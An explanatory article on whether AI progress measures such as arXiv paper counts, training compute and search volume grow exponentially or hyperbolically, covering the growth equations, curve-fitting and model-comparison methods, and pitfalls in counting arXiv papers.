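# Is AI growth exponential or hyperbolic? Testing the claim on arXiv papers, training compute and Google searches

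## The claim, and how exponential and hyperbolic growth differ

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. Savings that earn 7 per cent a year, for example, double about every ten years, whatever the balance. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity rises. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The quantity therefore goes to infinity at a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and its date is the pole date, written t_s. An exponential has no pole date, because it eventually passes any level but is still finite at every date.

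The difference matters for artificial intelligence because several measures of the field have risen steeply for years, and some writers read such curves as hyperbolic. These measures include the number of AI papers on arXiv (the open repository where researchers post their work), the training compute of large models (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them) and the volume of Google searches about AI. No single study seems to have fitted all three series, so judging the claim requires evidence from separate works.

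### What the claim consists of

In *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, Turchin (2021) collected several extrapolations of human history whose pole dates fall near 2030 and compared the growth of AI with them. As evidence from hardware, he cites a fall in the doubling time of computing power, from about four years at the beginning of the twentieth century to two years in its second half, and to one year for AI hardware in the age of neural networks. He therefore sees Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do, as part of a "hyper-exponential curve".

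A more recent, half-joking version comes from Pedersen (2026), whose blog post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* fits a hyperbola to five measures of AI progress. One of them, a count of papers about "emergent" behaviour, gives a pole date in 2034. Pedersen openly chose a hyperbola because an exponential doesn't reach infinity in finite time, so it can't give a date for the singularity. This means the curve was chosen for the kind of result it gives. Fitting a hyperbola always returns some value of t_s, even if that value is only the edge of the range searched, and Pedersen reports that a straight line fitted the other four measures better.

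The claim has two parts. The first is that the series accelerate, meaning that their percentage growth rate has risen. Any such growth is superexponential, and whether it happened can be checked against past data. The second is that the acceleration leads to a pole date, which is a claim about the form of the curve beyond the last data point. Writers often make both claims at once. For instance, an essay on the history of economic growth from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy treats reaching infinity in finite time as a consequence of projecting superexponential growth forward. This is correct for the simplest growth equation but false for others, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows with a counterexample given below.

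A steep trend alone supports neither step. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. Ten years at that pace would multiply compute almost ten million times, but the growth rate would stay the same. Turchin blurs this point when he places a steady rise in the number of AI researchers next to his hyperbolic forecasts. He describes the rise as exponential, tenfold a decade with a doubling every 2.2 years. Tenfold a decade is in fact a doubling every three years, but the growth rate is constant on either figure.

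Exponential growth might be the opening phase of something faster. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) models this possibility. While human engineers of fixed ability design AI, its level grows exponentially. Once AI is the better engineer, its own level replaces the human one in the equation and growth becomes hyperbolic. If AI's level doubles every 18 months and humans start a hundred times ahead, the model gives about ten years of exponential growth, then a pole, where the level becomes infinite, 2.16 years later. Kendiukhov offers these numbers as an illustration and remarks that present exponential trends are fully consistent with the model. They are equally consistent with a model in which AI never takes over the engineering, because both models give the same curve for the first ten years. During that period,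 an observer could not tell from the curve alone which model is right.

### Two curves from one equation

Both kinds of growth come out of a single equation:

dx/dt = k·x^r

Here x is the quantity, dx/dt is its growth per unit of time, k is a constant and r is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, k·x^(r − 1). If r = 1, that rate equals k whatever the size of x. If r is above 1, the rate rises with x. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential; Ord gives the example of r = ½, where x grows with the square of time. The forum essay *Hyperbolic takeoff* explains that k only sets the time scale, so switching from years to seconds changes only k, while r is a pure number that determines the degree of acceleration.

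When r = 1, the solution is the exponential x = x₀·e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value. Its doubling time is constant at ln 2/k, or roughly 0.69/k.

For r above 1, collecting the x terms on one side and integrating gives

x^(−(r − 1)) = (r − 1)·k·(t_s − t)

where t_s comes in as the constant of integration. The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at t = t_s. The left-hand side is x raised to a negative power, and that can shrink to zero only if x grows without limit. Solving for x gives the hyperbola in its usual form:

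x = A/(t_s − t)^q, with q = 1/(r − 1)

The constant A sets the height of the curve, and q is the hyperbola power. An exponent of r = 2 gives q = 1, the simplest hyperbola; r = 1.5 gives q = 2, and r = 3 gives q = ½. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) write the exponent as 1 + δ and find the same result, a power of 1/δ.

The doubling time follows from asking how long a wait D makes x twice as large. The distance to the pole must shrink from (t_s − t) to (t_s − t)·2^(−1/q), so

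D = (t_s − t)(1 − 2^(−1/q))

Each doubling thus takes a fixed share of the remaining time. The share is half for q = 1, 29 per cent for q = 2 and about 7 per cent for q = 10.

A quantity that equals 1 today, with q = 1 and a pole ten years away, doubles after 5 years, then after another 2.5, then after another 1.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and this continues up to the pole at year ten. The table compares this quantity with an exponential that starts at the same value and doubles every five years.

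| Years from start | Hyperbola with a pole at year 10 | Exponential doubling every 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 8.75 | 8 | 3.36 |
| 9.375 | 16 | 3.67 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 3.94 |

In the top rows, which cover the first five years, the two curves are never more than about 6 per cent apart. Yearly counts of papers or searches can easily vary by more than that, so half the time to the pole can pass before the difference becomes clear.

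Many published doubling times are calculated from the growth rate at a single moment, as ln 2 divided by the rate. This formula gives the time the next doubling will take if growth is exponential, but it overestimates that time if growth is hyperbolic, because the growth rate rises in the meantime. For example, the quantity in the table starts with a growth rate of 10 per cent a year, for which the formula gives a doubling time of 6.9 years, but it doubles in 5 years.

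The growth rate of a hyperbola at any moment is q/(t_s − t), which means that the time left until the pole is q divided by the current growth rate. This simple relation shows how fragile a pole date is. Suppose a series is growing at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year. If r is 1.1, the pole is 20 years away. If r is 1.05, it is 40 years away, and if r is exactly 1 it never comes. An estimate of r would need to be very precise to separate these cases. The forum post *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* gives an example from AI. It fits hyperbolas to the time horizon, a measure by the evaluation group METR of the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. On the same data the pole date moved from November 2025 with q = 1 to December 2027 with q = 5. (The author has since conceded that the post's comparison with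 an exponential was invalid.)

On an ordinary graph, both curves look flat at first and then rise sharply, so a reader cannot tell them apart by eye. A logarithmic scale gives every doubling the same height, so an exponential becomes a straight line whose slope is its growth rate. A hyperbola still bends upward on this scale, getting steeper until it becomes vertical at t_s.

World population is the best-known series with such a bend. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that population first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,440 years (a time constant of 2,080 years). Growth gradually became faster than exponential, and from around 1700 population followed a hyperbola with q = 1 and an extrapolated pole in 2030. The Slate Star Codex blog essay *1960* illustrates the idea with a simplified example in which 100 million people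 live in 1 AD and the doubling time starts at 1,000 years, then shrinks. If the doubling time halved with each doubling, infinitely many doublings would be complete by about the year 2000.

### Other causes of an upward bend

Kendiukhov suggests that an upward bend away from a straight line on a log scale can be a sign of an approaching singularity. But at least three other kinds of growth produce the same bend without becoming infinite at a finite date.

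Double-exponential growth is the clearest example of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord obtains it from dx/dt = x·log x, where the amount added rises slightly faster than in proportion to x. He tests whether a growth equation has a pole by adding up the time x takes to make each small increase. If the equation is dx/dt = x^r with r above 1, the total stays below a fixed limit however large x gets, so there is a pole. For x·log x the total grows without limit, so there is none. The logarithm of x grows exponentially in this case, so a quantity that goes from 10 to 100 in one period reaches 10,000 in the next period of equal length and 100 million in the one after. Its growth rate keeps rising and its doubling time approaches zero. According to Ord, the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to explain how a finite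 world could produce infinite knowledge.

Growth that accelerates more gently can also look explosive without having a pole. Ord gives the example of growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in successive months, which would produce e^(0.05t²) if the pattern continued. He concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a finite range can neither confirm a pole nor rule one out. He adds that a measured r above 1 is still limited evidence for one.

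Doubling times give a rough way to tell a hyperbola from a double exponential. On a hyperbola, the doubling time falls along a straight line that reaches zero at t_s. On a double exponential, the doubling time, computed from the momentary growth rate, halves at regular intervals and never reaches zero. Telling the two apart takes more data than Turchin's three doubling times of four years, two years and one year. He ties them to broad periods, so the exact years are open to choice. If they are placed at 1905, 1975 and 2015, they lie close to a straight line that reaches zero around 2050. If the earliest is moved to 1925, the decline slows over time and the doubling time halves every 40 or 50 years, much as it would on a double exponential. The three figures are some evidence of acceleration, but they are too rough to date t_s, especially since the last describes AI hardware and the others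 describe computing in general.

The same figures would also fit a piecewise exponential, in which each period has its own constant growth rate. On a log scale, it consists of straight segments that meet at corners. If the points scatter, a corner is hard to distinguish from the smooth bend of a hyperbolic curve, but growth continues at a constant rate after a corner, whereas hyperbolic growth keeps speeding up. A wave of investors willing to pay for larger training runs would be enough to move growth from one constant rate to another, without any feedback from AI to AI. In *Training compute of frontier AI models*, Epoch AI compared a faster growth rate, a break in the trend and hyperbolic growth on its compute data. None was robustly better than a single exponential, although Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration.

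A bend can appear even when no part of the series changes its growth rate, if the total combines a slow exponential and a fast one. The growth rate of the sum is the average of the two rates, weighted by each part's share, and the fast part's share keeps rising. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 950 on old topics whose output doubles every ten years and 50 on a new topic whose output doubles every year. The field's doubling time, calculated from its instantaneous growth rate, is 6.9 years at the start and 1.7 years five years later. A straight line through those two values would reach zero, implying a pole, before the end of year seven. But the doubling time in year ten is still just over one year, and it can never fall below one.

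Kendiukhov is therefore too confident when he writes that noise can make a hyperbola look exponential but that an exponential trend cannot pass for a hyperbola. That may hold for the single exponentials he simulated, but totals that pool several topics, or several kinds of AI model, are mixtures, and a mixture of exponentials with different growth rates curves upward on a log scale, as a hyperbola does.

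Multiplying exponentials, by contrast, produces another exponential. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. This figure is the product, rounded down, of yearly growth factors of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from rising investment and 3 from more efficient algorithms. The combined growth is faster than any of the three, but its rate is still constant, so the forecast is exponential.

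### Curves that level off

Most things that grow run into a limit. The standard description is the logistic curve, an S-shape that solves

dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/K)

where K is the ceiling. The growth rate is k·(1 − x/K). When x is at 1 per cent of the ceiling, the rate is still 99 per cent of k, and the curve is an exponential for all practical purposes. At a tenth of the ceiling the rate is down by a tenth. At half the ceiling it has halved, and from there on even the absolute yearly gains shrink. A log-scale plot starts out straight and then bends downward. A long exponential stretch consequently reveals very little about where the ceiling lies, or whether one exists.

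A simple logistic curve never bends upward on a log scale, so a real upward bend is evidence against it. Growth could still reach a ceiling, though, because hyperbolic growth can level off too. Genewein and colleagues, who treat hyperbolic growth as a possible result of AI improving AI, expect frictions in finite systems to lower growth rates long before the pole. Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes the quantity would actually become infinite. He writes that their defenders make the more modest claim that, for some period, a quantity may follow a hyperbola more closely than equally simple alternatives such as an exponential. This claim can be tested on data that end well before t_s.

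Johansen and Sornette derive hyperbolic growth from the logistic equation by letting its ceiling, K, rise. If K rises more than in proportion to x, the term that slows growth drops out, leaving dx/dt = k·x^r with r above 1. For a count of papers, the ceiling might be the number that all capable people and machines could write. For this derivation to apply, that capacity would have to rise faster than the count.

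## How to fit the rival curves and compare them fairly

The rival curves look very similar over a short stretch of data, so the apparent best fit depends heavily on how the analyst prepares the series and measures the errors. Most of the literature on this problem concerns earthquakes, epidemics, population and financial bubbles rather than AI, but the difficulties are the same: few data points, a lot of noise and often an unknown pole date. The steps below are in the order an analyst would take them.

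### 1. Choose flows rather than running totals

A count of papers can be a flow (the number published each year) or a cumulative total (all papers published so far). Flows are safer to fit, because each total contains all the earlier ones, which makes the series deceptively smooth. If a field's output grows by 25 per cent a year, its cumulative total is about five times the latest yearly count, so a count that is 20 per cent too high raises the total by only 4 per cent. The same error stays in every later total. Standard fitting methods assume that each point has its own independent error, so they overstate the precision of a curve fitted to cumulative totals.

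In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) simulated 500 epidemics of 39 weeks at each of three noise levels, then fitted the same model to the weekly cases and to the cumulative cases. On average, both fits gave fairly accurate estimates of how easily the disease spreads. But the 99 per cent confidence intervals from the cumulative data contained the true value only about 25 per cent of the time. The review *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* similarly found that, among published models, the median confidence interval was about 85 per cent narrower in those of cumulative counts, although these models came from different papers and may have differed in other ways.

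Accumulation also changes the shape of the curve. If the flow follows a hyperbola with q = 2, the total approaches a hyperbola with q = 1, so the same process gives two different exponents. Starting the total from zero at an arbitrary date also makes it grow very fast at first, which can hide a later acceleration.

For training compute, each model is a separate point, but the analyst must decide whether to include every model or only those that set records. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) studied six measures of data storage, data transmission and computing speed, most of them going back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the records, which made gaps in the historical data less of a problem. They found that the errors of neighbouring points were correlated, so their model includes a correlation that weakens as the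 time between points grows.

### 2. Plot the logarithm and compare doubling times

The analyst divides the series into successive windows, fits a straight line to each on a log scale and checks whether the doubling time (ln 2 divided by the slope) shrinks from one window to the next. *Imprints of log-periodicity in thermoacoustic systems close to lean blowout* (2022), a study of combustion shortly before the flame goes out, uses a more direct version of the test, marking the moments at which a measured quantity has doubled and checking whether the intervals between them get shorter.

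Longer windows give more precise estimates of growth but leave fewer estimates to compare. Suppose the counts scatter by about 10 per cent around a trend that doubles every two years. If the analyst calculates growth from the two ends of a two-year window, a typical error can put the estimated doubling time anywhere between 1.7 and 2.5 years. A four-year window narrows that range to between 1.8 and 2.2 years, but a twelve-year series has only three such windows.

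Comparing growth rates fitted to separate periods can reveal acceleration that is hard to detect within each period. Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, fitted an exponential and a hyperbola to carbon dioxide levels from 1850 to 1954 and from 1959 to 2009. The two curves fitted about equally well in each period, but the exponential's growth rate rose from 0.66 per cent a year in the first to 1.6 per cent in the second. This suggests acceleration but is not conclusive, because the early data come from ice cores and the later data from air samples. Each exponential also had its own constant baseline, so the two rates describe growth above different levels.

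The test can also reveal slowing growth in a series that looks exponential. *A New Method to Determine the Presence of Continuous Variation in Parameters* (2021) examines sales figures that seem to grow exponentially from 2003 to 2007. The yearly differences between their logarithms shrink, so the percentage growth rate was falling. A Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve whose growth rate decays exponentially, fits the sales figures better than an exponential or a logistic curve.

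### 3. Regress the growth rate on the level

Taking logarithms of the percentage growth rate, g = k·x^(r − 1), gives

log g = log k + (r − 1)·log x

A plot of log g against log x is therefore a straight line with slope r − 1, which equals 1/q. A flat line means exponential growth, a rising line means superexponential growth and a falling line means the growth rate is falling. If x declines in some windows, g is negative there and has no logarithm, so the analyst can plot g itself against log x and check whether the slope is positive or negative.

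The same plot separates the other candidates too, at least when the data are clean.

| Curve | How the growth rate changes as the level x rises |
|---|---|
| Exponential | Stays constant |
| Piecewise exponential | Jumps from one constant value to another |
| Hyperbola | Rises in proportion to x^(1/q) |
| Double exponential | Rises in a straight line with log x |
| Logistic | Falls in a straight line with x, to zero at the ceiling |
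| Gompertz | Falls in a straight line with log x, to zero at the ceiling |

For example, suppose a series grows at a continuous rate of 20 per cent a year when its level is 100 and 40 per cent when its level is 10,000. The slope is log 2/log 100, or 0.15, so r is 1.15 and q is about 6.6. Dividing q by the current growth rate, 0.4, puts the pole about 17 years after the second measurement. If the second growth rate were 30 per cent instead, the pole would be about 38 years away.

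Noise can bias the slope of this line, because the growth rate and the level are calculated from the same numbers. Suppose a series grows steadily at 20 per cent a year and one count is 10 per cent too high. Growth into that year appears to be about 30 per cent, and growth out of it about 10 per cent. Pairing each growth rate with the level at the end of the interval matches the high rate with the overstated level. Across a noisy series, this produces an upward slope even when growth never accelerated. Pairing growth with the starting level creates the opposite bias. Using the average of the two log levels is better, because the two biases cancel if the errors at both ends are similar in size.

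A rising line is evidence that growth has accelerated, but not that the higher level caused the acceleration. The level rises over time, so a growth rate that climbed for outside reasons would produce much the same line.

### 4. Fit every candidate to the same data with the same error measure

A fair comparison should include at least an exponential, a piecewise exponential, a hyperbola and a logistic curve, all fitted to the same data points and evaluated with the same definition of error.

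An analyst can defend fitting curves on raw values or on logarithms, but a fair comparison uses the same scale for both curves. The withdrawn comparison on METR's time horizons made the mistake of fitting one curve on raw values and its rival on logarithms. The scale matters because least squares, the usual method, chooses the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors. Suppose a curve predicts 1 where the true value is 2, and 100 where the true value is 200. On a log scale, both errors are about 0.69, but in raw units the squared errors are 1 and 10,000. Least squares on raw values will therefore fit the last few points closely, where the values are largest, and almost ignore the rest.

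Logarithms suit a question about percentage growth, and they make the fitting simple. The exponential becomes a straight line in t:

log x = log x₀ + k·t

For any chosen pole date, the hyperbola becomes a straight line in log(t_s − t):

log x = log A − q·log(t_s − t)

The analyst can run the second regression for many possible pole dates and record the error for each. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* recommends fixing t_s this way because direct fits to short, noisy series are "highly degenerate", meaning that many different solutions have errors within a few per cent of each other. Johansen and Sornette describe the results with t_s fixed as reliable and unique, which is true of the slope for a given pole date but doesn't determine which date to choose. In their plots of world population, poles in 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the recent acceleration.

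If papers or searches arrive independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A count of 25 then typically varies by 5, or 20 per cent, while a count of 10,000 varies by 100, or 1 per cent. A fit to logarithms gives both points the same weight, so the noisy early years have too much influence. Maximum likelihood corrects this by choosing the curve under which the observed counts are most probable. If the counts scatter more than a Poisson distribution allows, one can use a negative binomial distribution, as King and colleagues do for reported cases. It has an extra parameter for the additional scatter.

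A popular shortcut for hyperbolas is to plot the reciprocal, 1/x. *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017) explains that the reciprocal of a hyperbola with q = 1 falls in a straight line, which reaches zero at the pole date. The plot is useful for looking at the data, but fitting the line by least squares gives a biased date, because taking reciprocals distorts the errors and the assumptions of least squares no longer hold. Volcanologists have long used such lines to forecast eruptions from accelerating earthquakes. In *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011) tested the method on 200 simulated records with a known pole at day 1,000, and every forecast made in the last third of the period was too early. For the 1989 eruption of Mount Etna, the method routinely gave a date that had already passed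 when the forecast was made. Their alternative, a generalised linear model, fits the curve (a + b·t)^(−q), with the pole at −a/b, to the original data and keeps their natural error distribution. In the simulations, its forecasts converged on the correct date.

### 5. Penalise extra parameters

An exponential has two parameters, a starting value and a growth rate. A hyperbola has three: A, q and t_s. The extra one lets it imitate the exponential as closely as the analyst likes. If g is the growth rate at the start, the hyperbola is

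x = x₀·(1 − g·t/q)^(−q)

and its pole lies q/g years from the start. As q grows, the pole moves further away and the formula approaches x₀·e^(gt). Take a growth rate of 50 per cent a year for ten years. The exponential multiplies the starting value by 148. A hyperbola with q = 100 and a pole 200 years away multiplies it by 169, and one with q = 1,000 and a pole 2,000 years away by 150.

The exponential is therefore nested within the hyperbola, as its limit when q goes to infinity. *Bubble, Critical Zone and the Crash of Royal Ahold*, which fits hyperbolas to a retailer's sales, also notes this limit. When q is free, the best hyperbola never fits the sample noticeably worse than the best exponential, and it usually fits slightly better because it can curve slightly to fit noise. A slightly better fit is therefore not evidence of a pole.

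Nagy and colleagues use the nesting to test whether growth is exponential. They fit a parameter λ, equal to −1/q, which is zero for an exponential, negative for a hyperbola and positive for growth slower than exponential. The test is whether the confidence interval for λ includes zero. The interval lay below zero for all six of their measures, which is good evidence that growth was faster than exponential.

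Two scores are commonly used to compare curves that are not nested, and a lower value is better for both. AIC, the Akaike information criterion, is 2p − 2·ln L, where p is the number of free parameters and L is the likelihood, the probability of the data under the fitted curve. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, is p·ln n − 2·ln L, where n is the number of data points, so it penalises an extra parameter more than AIC does when there are eight or more points. With 15 yearly counts, a hyperbola with one more parameter than an exponential gets the lower BIC only if it makes the data at least about four times as probable.

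*Growth rates of modern science* (2020) shows how BIC penalizes extra parameters in fits to long-run counts of scientific publications. Splitting a single exponential into two segments reduced the mean squared error only from 0.152 to 0.150, too little to justify the added parameters, so BIC worsened from −420 to −415. A third segment reduced the error to 0.006 and BIC to −1,157, clearly justifying its parameters.

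Piecewise exponentials are often the hyperbola's most serious rivals. In the study by Nagy and colleagues, a two-piece exponential had a better BIC than the hyperbola on five of the six measures, while a double exponential had a worse BIC than the hyperbola on four. The differences were too small to rank these three curves, and the study could rule out only the single exponential. Even with over a century of data, the results supported acceleration but didn't settle whether the curve has a pole.

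Short series make the choice harder still. Bell, Greenhough and colleagues (2011), in *Challenges for forecasting based on accelerating rates of earthquakes at volcanoes*, simulated 500 exponential and 500 hyperbolic earthquake sequences and used BIC to classify them. BIC identified the right curve for 70 per cent of sequences with 20 events, 90 per cent with 100 events and 99 per cent with 1,000. These were favourable conditions, since the pole date was known and only two curves were possible. In another simulation, they cut off a hyperbolic sequence 20 days before its pole and treated the cut-off as the pole. BIC then slightly favoured the exponential. Failing to find a hyperbola is therefore weak evidence against one if the series could end well before its pole.

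AIC and BIC only rank the candidates, so the best one may still fit poorly. When Bell, Greenhough and colleagues analysed the earthquakes before the 1983 eruption of Kilauea, far more than one in twenty daily counts fell outside each curve's 95 per cent range, so they considered neither curve valid. A plot of the errors over time is a simple check. Long runs of points above and then below the curve mean that the curve has the wrong shape or that the errors are correlated.

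Simulated data provide a stricter test. Hardebeck, Felzer and Michael (2008), in *Improved tests reveal that the accelarating moment release hypothesis is statistically insignificant*, examined the claim that seismic energy release speeds up before large earthquakes. They found that the apparent pattern was not statistically significant and called for tests against artificial records that contain realistic clusters of earthquakes. An analyst of AI data can do something similar by simulating many series from the fitted exponential, with realistic noise, and fitting both curves to each. If the hyperbola often gains as large an advantage on these series as on the real one, its advantage on the real series is weak evidence of hyperbolic growth.

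The choice of period can also change which curve fits better. *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (2016) compares linear with exponential growth in income per person. AIC favoured linear growth in 11 of 18 countries on the full sample, but in four on a restricted sample. An analyst should therefore repeat the comparison with several starting dates and report any change in the result. The choice of criterion can matter too. For Italy, AIC and BIC favoured different models on the same data.

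### 6. Hold back later data and score the predictions

A curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits a hyperbola with q = 1 to world economic output from the year 1 to 1973. The curve accounts for 99.56 per cent of the variation in the data (R² = 0.9956), but it reaches infinity at its pole in 1987. (The paper argues that q = 2 suits economic output better.) Nagy and colleagues warn that their own fits are unreliable as forecasts, even with penalties for extra parameters, because they tested the curves on the data used to fit them.

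An out-of-sample test avoids this problem. The analyst fits every curve to the data up to some date, predicts the later points and measures the errors on the scale chosen in step 4. Repeating the test with one more point in the fitting period each time gives a series of scores, as in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026).

Prediction separates the curves better than fitting does. The hyperbola and the exponential tabulated in the previous section are hard to tell apart over the first five years, but by year 7.5 the hyperbola is 41 per cent higher.

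Sometimes the fitted pole falls inside the held-out period, and the hyperbola then has no valid prediction for the points after the pole. Leaving those points out of the score would hide this failure, so the analyst should decide in advance how to penalise it, for instance by assigning a very large error.

Real data are also likely to give worse results than simulations suggest. *The limits of predictability of volcanic eruptions from accelerating rates of earthquakes* (2013) found larger forecast errors for real earthquake sequences than for artificial ones, especially close to the eruption. With only a few held-back years, one unusual year can decide the result.

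### 7. Report an interval for the pole date

A single pole date doesn't show how many other dates fit almost as well, but the errors recorded for each possible t_s in step 4 can be used to calculate an interval. The usual 95 per cent interval includes every date for which −2·ln L is within 3.84 of its lowest value. This is called a profile likelihood interval, because the other parameters are refitted for each date. *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast of the Burst* (Filimonov, Demos and Sornette) applies a refined version to the critical date in a model of financial bubbles.

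The intervals can be very wide. With 15 points and independent errors of equal size on the log scale, the rule keeps every pole date whose sum of squared errors is within 29 per cent of the smallest. Solutions whose errors differ by only a few per cent, such as those Johansen and Sornette describe, would all stay in the interval. For carbon dioxide over the whole period from 1850 to 2009, Hüsler and Sornette call the hyperbola the clear winner, with squared errors 12 per cent lower than the exponential's. Under this rule, that difference would exclude the exponential only if the data contained at least about 30 independent points.

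As t_s moves further into the future and q adjusts, the hyperbola approaches an exponential. If the exponential fits the data within the same threshold, the interval for t_s has no upper end, and the result is something like "after 2031, or never". An analyst who fixes q in advance will miss this. With q fixed at 1, for example, a very distant pole gives an almost flat line, which fits any growing series badly. The interval then always has an upper end, but only because of the assumption about q.

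An interval for the pole date can have an upper end and still be too wide to be useful. Nagy and colleagues rejected the exponential for all six measures but judged every pole date too uncertain for meaningful timing. The interval also depends on the chosen formula. For world population, Johansen and Sornette obtained a pole in 2078 from a hyperbola with a free pole date. Their headline estimate, 2052 plus or minus ten years, comes from a broader analysis that adds oscillations, and its range excludes 2078.

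### Checklist for judging a published fit

- Check that the series consists of flows and that its last period is complete. A high R² on running totals is worthless as evidence.
- Look for a piecewise exponential among the candidates. Beating a single exponential shows acceleration at most.
- Make sure that all the curves share the same data and error scale, and that a free baseline, if there is one, is available to all of them.
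- Count the free parameters, including breakpoints and the pole date, and see whether the score penalises them.
- Ask whether the result survives a different starting date and the removal of the last two or three points.
- Look for predictions of data that the author did not use in the fit.
- Find the interval for t_s, check that q was free to vary, and see whether the interval has an upper end.

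## Counts of AI papers on arXiv

The paper counts are the easiest of the three series to test, because anyone can look them up and they go back to the 1990s. They also depend heavily on which papers the analyst counts. Growth has been steep and has sometimes accelerated, but hyperbolic growth requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, and it does not do so in any of the arXiv series below.

### What goes into a count

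Authors who post a paper choose a primary category and can cross-list the paper in others. Most AI research falls under cs.AI (artificial intelligence), cs.LG (machine learning), cs.CL (computation and language) and cs.CV (computer vision). arXiv's category listings include cross-lists, so the cs.AI entries in *Authors and titles for recent submissions* include papers whose primary category is cs.CL. A paper on reasoning in language models can therefore appear in three categories, and adding the three totals counts it three times. The software company MoClaw (2026) added cs.AI, cs.CL and cs.LG to get 114,888 papers for 2025, and concedes that the sum measures attention to the categories rather than unique papers.

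The totals for computer science as a whole avoid this problem. *Article statistics for 2025* gives 136,823 articles and, separately, 15,395 cross-lists from other fields. However, the total also includes many papers unrelated to AI.

Keyword searches measure the use of a particular phrase. Systems Mechanobiology, whose notebooks chart arXiv activity, treats the wording of a query as part of the measurement, so changing the phrase starts a new series. The count for a newly coined phrase can grow much faster than the field, because the phrase starts near zero and then spreads through research already under way. This applies to "large language model" and to "emergent", the search term used to estimate the pole date in 2034.

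Single months are unreliable too, and whole years are safer, partly because submissions bunch around conference deadlines. *Authors and titles for October 2015* (2015) lists 174 cs.LG entries, and *Authors and titles for cs.LG in Nov 2015* lists 445. Even when the same month is compared five years apart, the growth rate depends on the month chosen. Between *Authors and titles for cs.AI in Jan 2020* and *Authors and titles for January 2025* (2025), cs.AI went from 354 entries to 2,534, doubling every 1.8 years. Between *Authors and titles for October 2020* (2020) and *Authors and titles for October 2025* (2025), it went from 1,101 to 4,912, doubling every 2.3 years.

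### A surge that came from the search settings

arXiv's advanced search can sort papers by the date of their original submission or of their most recent version. The choice can create an apparent explosion, as the mathematical physicist Peter Woit found out in February 2026. Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, counted papers in hep-th, the category for theoretical high-energy physics, to see whether AI-written papers were flooding it. Submissions seemed to have nearly doubled. A reader then pointed out that he had searched by most recent date, and Woit added the counts by original date.

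| December | By most recent version | By original submission |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 634 | 800 |
| 2023 | 684 | 811 |
| 2024 | 780 | 815 |
| 2025 | 1,192 | 855 |

When papers are counted by original date, growth never exceeds 5 per cent. In the middle column, growth rises from 8 per cent to 14 and then 53 per cent, and the doubling time falls from about 9 years to 5 and then 1.6, as it would under hyperbolic growth.

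The reason is that a search by most recent date gives each paper only the date of its newest version. A 2024 paper revised in December 2025 is counted in December 2025 and not in 2024, so recent months include both new papers that have not yet been revised and older papers that just were. One commenter under Woit's post simulated a steady flow of papers, each with an early correction and a later revision after journal review, and got the same surge in the latest months. The same search run a year later would show the surge in that year's latest months.

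Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, reproduced Woit's first set of counts almost exactly (one month differed by two papers), then re-ran the searches by original date. Woit had counted correctly but used the wrong date setting. In a comment under Woit's post, Chang says that cs.AI shows the same pile-up more clearly than hep-th. The monthly and yearly listings used in this section file papers under their original identifiers, so revisions don't move them.

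### A 23-month doubling and the poles it implies

Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) report in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* that the number of AI papers posted to arXiv per month grows exponentially and doubles roughly every 23 months. They give this figure as background to their main task, predicting which concepts AI researchers would combine next. To do that, they built a network of concepts from 143,000 arXiv papers posted between 1992 and 2020. Their categories are cs.AI, cs.LG, cs.NE (neural and evolutionary computing) and stat.ML (machine learning within statistics). They leave out cs.CL and cs.CV, so the figure doesn't cover all of AI.

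Krenn and colleagues did not fit a hyperbola, but their doubling time of 23 months can be used to estimate when one would reach its pole. If the next doubling after October 2022 takes 23 months, a hyperbola with q = 1 reaches its pole after twice that time, in August 2026. With q = 3, a doubling takes about 21 per cent of the remaining time, so the pole comes after 111 or 112 months, around the start of 2032. If the 23 months is instead a doubling time calculated from the instantaneous growth rate, both poles come about a year earlier.

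The simplest hyperbola has therefore already failed. It implied that output in July 2026, one month before its pole, would be 46 times the level of October 2022. *Authors and titles for July 2026* lists 4,580 cs.AI papers, only about four times the count for October 2020. cs.AI has also grown faster than cs.LG, the other large category in the group.

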